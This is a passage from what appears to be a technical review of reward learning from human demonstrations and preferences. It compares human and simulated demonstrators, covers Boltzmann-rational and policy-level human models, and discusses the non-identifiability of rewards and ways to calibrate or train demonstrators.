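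Five people per rule is also a small sample, and Sobti and colleagues don't report how often people broke the rules or how their paths compared with optimal ones. They did publish the recordings, so other researchers could count the violations in each kind of layout. Violations may well be more common in designed layouts. If blue must come before green and the layout puts green on the direct route to blue, a participant can break the rule just by driving straight to blue.

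### Human and artificial demonstrations

In other comparisons, human data differed more from what simulations would suggest. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) studied the family of methods that includes GAIL and AIRL. In these methods, a program called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator, and the learner's reward depends on D. They varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task. For two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations from both a human operator and a program trained by reinforcement learning.

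The best design depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's reward formula, ln D − ln(1 − D), worked best with artificial demonstrations, while GAIL's, −ln(1 − D), did better with human ones. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states usually helped with artificial demonstrations but hurt with human ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and stronger regularization to keep the discriminators from memorizing quirks.

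The two formulas differ mainly on steps that the demonstrator would not have taken. At D = 0.99, both give a reward of about 4.6. At D = 0.01, AIRL's formula gives a heavy penalty of −4.6, while GAIL's gives 0.01. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this penalty does harm when the learner cannot match the person exactly. People may pause to think. The operator in these recordings could also decide when the task was finished, while the learner's attempts always lasted 200 steps. Some of the hammer recordings scored so low that they were probably failures.

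These findings come from only two tasks, and the mismatch in length may explain part of them. Orsini and colleagues also measured how well the learned behavior performed, not whether the learned reward was right. Still, their results are a reason for caution about ED-AIRL's ranking against other methods, which is based on artificial experts and could change with human ones.

Real people can also repeat the same mistake, which the Boltzmann-rational model does not expect. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A for four days although route B is better. If the learner already knows the reward, the Boltzmann-rational model makes the same prediction on the fifth day as on the first, because it treats the choices as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person chooses a whole policy and keeps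 to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Under this Boltzmann policy distribution, each action is evidence about the person's policy and therefore about what they will do next.

Suppose β = 1, a habit of taking route A is worth 2 less than a habit of taking route B, and people never change their route. The policy distribution gives A a probability of 12% on the first day and, if the person takes A that day, 100% on every later day. A model with independent choices and the same gap gives A a probability of 12% every day. The difference would also matter for inferring a reward. If the learner doesn't know whether the person prefers A by 2 or B by 2, four trips along A favor a preference for A by about 3,000 to 1 if each trip is an independent choice, but by only 7 to 1 if all four come from one habit.

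Laidlaw and Dragan first tested the model on simulated people who walked around an obstacle. It beat the Boltzmann-rational model even when these people chose a side at random each time, because they never turned back halfway and the new model detected this pattern. Real people might turn back, so this part of the advantage may come from the simulation's simplicity.

Both models were then tested on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks cooperate to make and deliver soup. In all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution, which adapted to each player during a game of about three minutes, predicted them nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other games.

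The Boltzmann-rational model failed partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan left these out, the model did better, though still worse than the other two. They also set β at 10, the lowest value at which the simulated cooks still earned a reasonable reward, instead of fitting it to the players, so their study doesn't show how well a fitted β would have worked.

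The researchers knew the reward in Overcooked and left reward inference to future work. They expect a model that predicts people better to infer rewards better too, but it may not. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot did well with simulated teachers but showed no advantage with real ones.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, measured how well the learned reward worked with both simulated and real people. Their robot carries a cup of coffee and looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, such as the distance from a laptop. Wide variation may mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. The simulated people followed the learner's own formula, with a rationality coefficient of zero for any feature they ignored. Asking these simulated people about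 the features the robot had identified generally improved the reward faster than asking about random ones.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. The table shows how much three extra demonstrations per task changed the quality of the paths selected using the learned reward. A change of 1 would equal the full range of true rewards among the test paths.

| What the robot did first | Average change |
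|---|---|
| Asked for demonstrations without guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001), but this depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the learner gave the new demonstrations more weight for that feature and less for the others. With equal weights, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. When the researchers applied the unequal weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Participants said they had emphasized the named feature, which supports the unequal weighting. However, the simulated results gave little indication that the benefit with real people would be so small.

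Human and simulated data sometimes agree well. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports only slightly worse performance when eight people replaced a simulated rater, although people often gave different ratings to paths of similar value. For *CRED*, the average correlation with the true reward on the table task was 0.98 with simulated users, close to the median of 0.97 with people. On the street task, the figures were 0.91 and 0.78 respectively, but the people answered only six questions, while the simulated users needed about 16 to reach high accuracy. In both studies, people judged finished paths and did not have to act.

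### Language models as stand-ins

Language models could avoid the circularity, because their behavior does not come from the learner's formula. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), for example, uses them as demonstrators. Language models are useful substitutes for people only if they make similar mistakes, and comparisons so far have had mixed results.

*SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict the distribution of human responses. The best closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the human distribution, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks that involved working with an AI agent. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than real ones, and more capable models were not reliably more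 realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, where the simulators missed some real behaviors and produced others that real users didn't show.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) is closer to demonstration because its users cook in a simulated kitchen. The simulated users made the same kinds of mistakes as real participants, such as preparing food incorrectly, skipping or repeating steps, and assembling a dish in the wrong order. But they spoke to their assistant much more often than real participants did, possibly because the program kept prompting them to consider whether to speak.

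How often and where each mistake happens also matters for reward inference. If people skip a step once in five attempts, a simulated cook who skips it once in 50 will make a learning method look much too reliable. A language model has no hands and has never pushed a heavy object, so it may not make the same errors as people do with unfamiliar controls or physics.

According to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), direct comparisons of simulated and human behavior in interactive settings are scarce. None of them tests whether a language model's demonstrations in an unfamiliar environment lead to the same inferred reward as a person's.

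### Who demonstrated, and what researchers measured

The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Who took part | How unfamiliar the task was | Reward error measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Programs only | New mazes; altered robots that the experts had practiced with | Yes, as reward lost |
| Sobti and colleagues | 20 students | New layouts, simple controls, stated rules | No, error in the task rule |
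| Reddy and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 12 people | Difficult game, after 9 to 18 practice rounds | No |
| Hong and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 10 people, whose play trained one program | Difficult game | Yes |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 7 people | Slippery controls, after as much practice as they liked | Yes |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | 10 students | Robot arm with built-in difficulties | Yes |
| Milli and Dragan | About 60 people online | Simple grid, after practice | Yes, as correct guesses |
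| Orsini and colleagues | Programs, and a human operator on two tasks | Simulated hand; operator's experience not reported | No |
| Laidlaw and Dragan | Pairs of Overcooked players | Fixed kitchens; players' experience not reported | No |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 people, most with some robot experience | Robot arm guided by hand, after practice | Yes, as quality of selected paths |
| *CRED* | 25 people, who compared routes | Designed environments, fully visible | Yes |

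Among these studies, only the one by Sobti and colleagues had people demonstrate in environments that a learner had chosen to be informative. The others that collected human demonstrations and measured reward error used environments the researchers had set up.

### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

People may make mistakes in a designed environment because it is new to them or because it would be hard for anyone. The existing studies do not separate these causes. For instance, the Lunar Lander players might have needed more practice, or they might never have reacted fast enough.

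An experiment could separate the two by having people practice in different mazes. The researchers would use two easy mazes and two hard ones that require planning more steps ahead, and match all four on how much the better choice is worth. Half the participants would practice in one easy and one hard maze, and the other half in the remaining two. Everyone would then demonstrate in all four, in random order. Each maze would be familiar to half the participants and new to the rest, so differences between the mazes could not explain a difference between the groups.

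The researchers would pay participants according to a randomly assigned reward that the learner doesn't know. Participants would practice with different rewards, so that they learned how the maze worked without memorizing the best route. The main comparison would use each person's first recorded attempt, because a new maze soon becomes familiar. Suppose the share of correct choices came out like this:

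| | Practiced in this maze | New to this maze |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mazes | 95% | 90% |
| Hard mazes | 80% | 60% |

Difficulty would then lower practiced people's scores by 15 percentage points, while unfamiliarity would lower scores by 5 points in the easy mazes and 20 in the hard ones. Researchers who compared only a familiar easy maze with a new hard one would find a 35-point drop but could not tell how much came from each cause. If each person made one choice in a given maze, they would need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

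The learner would also infer a reward from each person's demonstrations, separately for each maze. The researchers would then measure how much reward a robot lost by acting on each inferred reward in mazes that nobody had used. For comparison, they could fit β to each person's choices in a practiced maze and run a simulated copy of that person through the new maze of the same difficulty. If real demonstrations led to consistently larger losses than the copies' demonstrations, simulations calibrated on familiar tasks would be underestimating the effect of unfamiliarity. The pattern of mistakes would help show whether the more likely cause was a shared false belief or a lower β.

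## Correcting the human model or preparing the demonstrator

When people's behavior doesn't fit the human model, a researcher can improve the model to help the learner interpret their mistakes. The researcher can also prepare people better before they demonstrate, which may prevent the mistakes.

### Why behavior cannot reveal both the reward and the errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, and the planner p is whatever turns a reward into behavior, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy,

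π = p(R).

In the simplest case, one person is a perfect maximizer of R and another is a perfect minimizer of −R. Let R be 1 for getting the coin in CoinRun and 0 otherwise. The maximizer goes to the coin because it is worth 1. The minimizer also goes to the coin, because it is worth −1 under −R and they always do what is worst for them. Whatever earns the most under R earns the least under −R, so the two people act alike in every level a learner could design. Yet a helpful robot should fetch the coin for the maximizer and keep it away from the minimizer.

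Cao and colleagues could prove that two environments determine the reward because they assumed a fixed human model. Without that assumption, adding environments doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward would then fit the behavior, because the person might be acting from a habit that produces the same actions whatever they want.

A robot that knows this little can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Suppose going left is worth 1 and going right −1, or the reverse, and the robot can't tell which. If it picks one side, it may get 2 less than the better choice would give, which is the largest possible loss. If it tosses a fair coin, it loses 1 on average in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and others that, however the robot acts, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible.

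When several explanations fit equally well, people often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A pair (p, R) and its opposite (−p, −R) are almost equally simple, because the programs differ by little more than two minus signs. Some absurd explanations, such as that a person wants nothing and acts from habit, are about as simple as any can be, because the program only has to describe the behavior. A realistic program must also specify the strength of every bias and account for details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic program is therefore longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which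 the right answer has the shortest program.

### Assumptions that break the tie

The Boltzmann-rational model rules out the reward minimizer by requiring β to be positive. Reversing the signs of both β and the action values leaves every probability the same, so a negative β would describe the minimizer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior and observing behavior cannot establish them. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

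A positive β rules out the minimizer, but it can't resolve subtler ambiguities, such as whether a person fears slipping on the blue tiles or dislikes them, because in both cases the person is trying to get what they want. To distinguish these cases, the learner needs tasks with known rewards, a restriction on what people might believe, or evidence about how the person reached the decision.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the last option with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read her reasoning would know which outcome she wanted. Asking her is less reliable, since people's judgments of their own values can change with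 something as minor as the order of the questions.

Comparisons between finished paths are similarly ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that these comparisons cannot separate what people value from how attentive they are and which answer they give by default. For any candidate reward and any levels of attention, some set of default answers would account for the same comparisons.

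### Learning a planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead of choosing it in advance. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each action in each state. Its layers approximate the action-value calculation. The learner can adjust either the network or the reward until the output matches a person's behavior.

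Their method for people whose reward is known in some tasks has two steps:

1. Train the network on the tasks with known rewards until it reproduces the person's behavior.
2. Keep the network fixed and, in each remaining task, adjust the reward until the output matches the behavior.

Their method for people whose rewards are all unknown has three:

1. Simulate a perfect planner on random tasks and train the network to imitate it.
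2. Use this network to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together to improve the fit.

Both methods assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption alone cannot distinguish a maximizer from a minimizer, because both are equally consistent. One method distinguishes them using known rewards, and the other by assuming that the person is close to optimal, which is why it starts from a perfect planner.

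Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. One simulated person planned perfectly and one was short-sighted. Two preferred immediate rewards, but only one of them foresaw their own temptation. Of the last two, one overestimated and the other underestimated the chance that their moves would go as intended. Each of the six also had a version that made random mistakes. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards used 7,000 of them to train its network. The table shows the reward a robot collected by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

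| Learner | People without random mistakes | People with random mistakes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect choices | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational choices | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network learned from the person, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network learned from the person, no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-perfect choices | 96 | 48 | 72 |

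Learning the planner improved the average by about 10 points over the Boltzmann-rational network when some rewards were known, and by about 7 when none were. The bottom row shows the loss from using a network at all. When people made no random mistakes, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong human model did better than either learned network. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. A better network would reduce the loss, so their result is not a general argument against learning the planner.

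Of the six, the overconfident people are closest to a demonstrator with a false belief about the dynamics, and learning from known rewards helped least in their case. This method scored 82% without random mistakes and 79% with them, while the better of the two fixed assumptions scored 87.5% and 84%.

The impossibility result also showed up in practice. When the researchers fitted the network and rewards together from scratch, without starting from a perfect planner, the robot collected only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version best predicted what people would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. It predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. A learner can therefore predict behavior well in a redesigned environment and still have a useless estimate of the reward.

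### Whether calibration carries over to a designed environment

The simulated people kept the same bias in every grid, so these tests relied on the assumption that errors carry over. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They expect it to hold for variations of one task, but think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

A model of the demonstrator's errors learned in calibration environments may fail in a designed environment that differs too much from them. Suppose every calibration maze has its reward within four steps. Someone who looks four steps ahead will make no planning errors there, so the learner will infer that they plan perfectly. It will then misinterpret their choices in a designed maze with a reward six steps away.

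A learned correction can also do more harm than no correction. Suppose two buttons are reversed in the calibration tasks, and people who haven't noticed choose the wrong option 82% of the time. The learner infers that each choice is evidence for the opposite option. If the buttons work normally in the designed environment, people will be right 82% of the time, and each correct choice will count as evidence of about 4.5 to 1 for the wrong reward. Three correct choices will bring the odds to about 90 to 1. A learner that assumed people were usually right would have reached the correct answer.

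The evidence for calibration comes from tasks that closely resemble the ones where the learner used the results. Reddy and colleagues kept the dynamics the same, and Ghosal and colleagues kept the same slippery controls. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, the learner reliably recovered the attention biases of simulated drivers from sets of 80 drives, but it knew the reward and chose from a list of possible biases. None of these studies measured people's errors in familiar environments and then used the results to infer a reward in a designed one.

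A researcher could calibrate the human model in the designed environment by paying people to reach a marked square before asking them to act on their own preferences. This would measure the relevant errors, the ones people make in that environment. But it would also make the environment familiar to them, so their errors might change before the real demonstrations began.

### Designing an environment to reveal the bias

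A learner can also choose environments that distinguish between hypotheses about the person's errors. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown chance of success, and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose the user correctly sees a success with probability u but mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

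ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If u = 1, v = 0.4 and μ = 0.5, then ν = 0.7. This user behaves exactly like an accurate one whose option really succeeds 70% of the time, so the observer can't tell them apart however long it watches. A learner that built the environment would usually know the real chances of success, so it might avoid this particular confusion.

Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, where people tend to discount a failure if they expected success. The observer can test for this by making the user's favored option fail several times in a row. A biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. In simulations, the test separated the two kinds of user almost completely within 16 rounds when the observer could also force the user's choices, and within 27 when it could not. The test may not work for a bias that doesn't depend on expectations.

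No people took part in the study by Biechy and colleagues. They warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, and they want a strict ban on fabricated results. A practice maze with real but surprising physics might be a more acceptable way to test whether someone changes their mind.

### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the human model instead of changing the model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually infers a reward from people's preferences between two behaviors. Participants compared short paths in a delivery game rather than giving demonstrations. Each move subtracted 1 from the score, a coin added 1, and reaching the destination added 50.

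The researchers worked with two models of how people choose between paths. Both use the Boltzmann-rational formula but score the paths differently. In the partial return model, a path's score is the reward collected along it. In the regret model, the score is the negative of the path's regret, so people prefer the path with better decisions.

The partial return and regret models can rank the same two paths differently. Suppose a van starts seven moves from its destination. One three-move path picks up a coin and ends eight moves away, while another goes straight toward the destination and ends four moves away. The partial return model ranks the coin path higher because its return so far is −2, compared with −3 for the direct path. The regret model ranks the direct path higher because the van can still finish with 43 points, compared with at most 40 after taking the coin path.

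Everyone learned the rewards and practiced driving the van. The researchers then tried three ways of moving people's answers toward one model or the other:

- showing each path's total reward or regret next to it;
- teaching people to calculate the model's score, with 18 practice comparisons, and then asking which path had the higher one;
- changing only the question, from which path people preferred to which had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

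In another experiment, people had the same training but then answered questions about a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The table shows the share of answers that matched the model's favored path, without and with the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the scores | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
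| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The changes toward partial return were statistically significant in all four experiments. The changes toward regret were significant only when people were shown the scores or trained in the same game. People's untrained answers already fit the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third model instead moved answers significantly toward the regret model, so the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict.

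Showing the scores requires knowing the reward, so it is only a proof of concept. The other experiments had very small groups, and their significance tests counted each answer as a separate observation, although each person gave about 50. The researchers also excluded people who failed a check of understanding or attention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

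Answers that fit the model better did not always lead to a better reward. After training in the same game, the partial return group's answers led to poor rewards, worse than the control group's, although the paper's conclusion says that all the training improved the learned rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor rewards to the questions. Adding 2 to the reward for every move changes the totals of two three-move paths equally, so answers comparing those paths can't rule out that change, however well people are trained. But each move would then add 1 instead of subtracting 1, and a robot would drive around forever instead of delivering anything. The learned rewards improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one path reached the destination early.

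### Whether training changes what people express

People who learn to answer by a rule may report what the rule implies instead of what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods don't change people's reward functions, only how people turn them into preferences. They also considered whether the training merely taught people more about the game's rewards. If so, they argue, a single group's answers should have fit every model best, but each group's answers fit its own target model best.

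That argument works better against the worry about learning the game than against the worry about distorting preferences. The researchers had assigned the rewards, so participants had no private preferences for the training to distort. The trained groups also answered a question about a score, which a person can calculate from memorized rewards. People judging their own preferences have no such numbers to work from.

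A survey suggests that people sometimes followed a rule they didn't fully accept. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), average agreement was 4.2 among people trained on partial return and 6.3 among those trained on regret. Training people in a rule they already find reasonable should carry less risk.

Untrained people may also change their behavior because they know it will train an AI system, as Treiman and others found in work cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of overriding a reward applies both to training people and to leaving them untrained. A machine overrides someone's reward when it puts them in a situation where their behavior serves that reward badly. By this definition, failing to help a confused person counts as much as misleading them. Checking for an override requires knowing the reward, so a researcher could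 test a training method on assigned rewards but not directly on private ones.

### Preparing people to demonstrate

For demonstrations, a matching instruction might be to take the best route to what you want, without exploring or trying to teach. It would help only if people understood the dynamics, planned well enough to find the route, could carry it out with the controls, and kept following the instruction in each new environment. The regret group's result in the spaceship game is a reason for caution. That group found it harder to concentrate than the partial return group did, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a demanding rule and then a new game had tired them.

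Instructions can change demonstrations, as they did for the Show and Do groups in the colored-tile experiment. Merker and colleagues told participants to demonstrate only what the robot didn't understand. They practiced this with one feature, the coffee, and then applied it to two others, the distances from a person and from a laptop. Naming the feature helped only when the learner also changed its weights, so the instruction and the human model had to change together.

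Researchers often prepare demonstrators without measuring the effect. Li and colleagues let people practice with each device until they felt confident. Vanc and colleagues had people do each task with one of their own hands before teaching it to a one-armed robot. They also gave them some safety rules, such as keeping away from the camera mount, which a learner unaware of the rules could mistake for a preference. Neither study had an unprepared group for comparison. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a more useful design with 26 people, which tests whether guidance in one task improves their teaching in a similar one. It measures how often the robot succeeds, so a study of inferred rewards would need to add its own measure.

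Explaining the dynamics beforehand seems sensible, but people may not take the explanation in. In the delivery game, participants steered the van through levels that each taught one or two rules. Even so, 9 of 19 people in one control group and 11 of 20 in another failed a later check, with questions such as what happens when the van hits a house. Some may not have been paying attention. A similar check before recording would show who needs more explanation. But excluding everyone who fails would leave a learner with demonstrations from only the people who find the environment easy.

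Confirmation bias could make practice less effective too. In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, the biased user had lost 17 times as much reward as an unbiased one after 1,000 rounds, because they often stayed with a poor option and discounted its failures. Extra practice would not help such a person. A researcher could ask a demonstrator who avoids the blue tiles out of fear to cross them once before recording starts.
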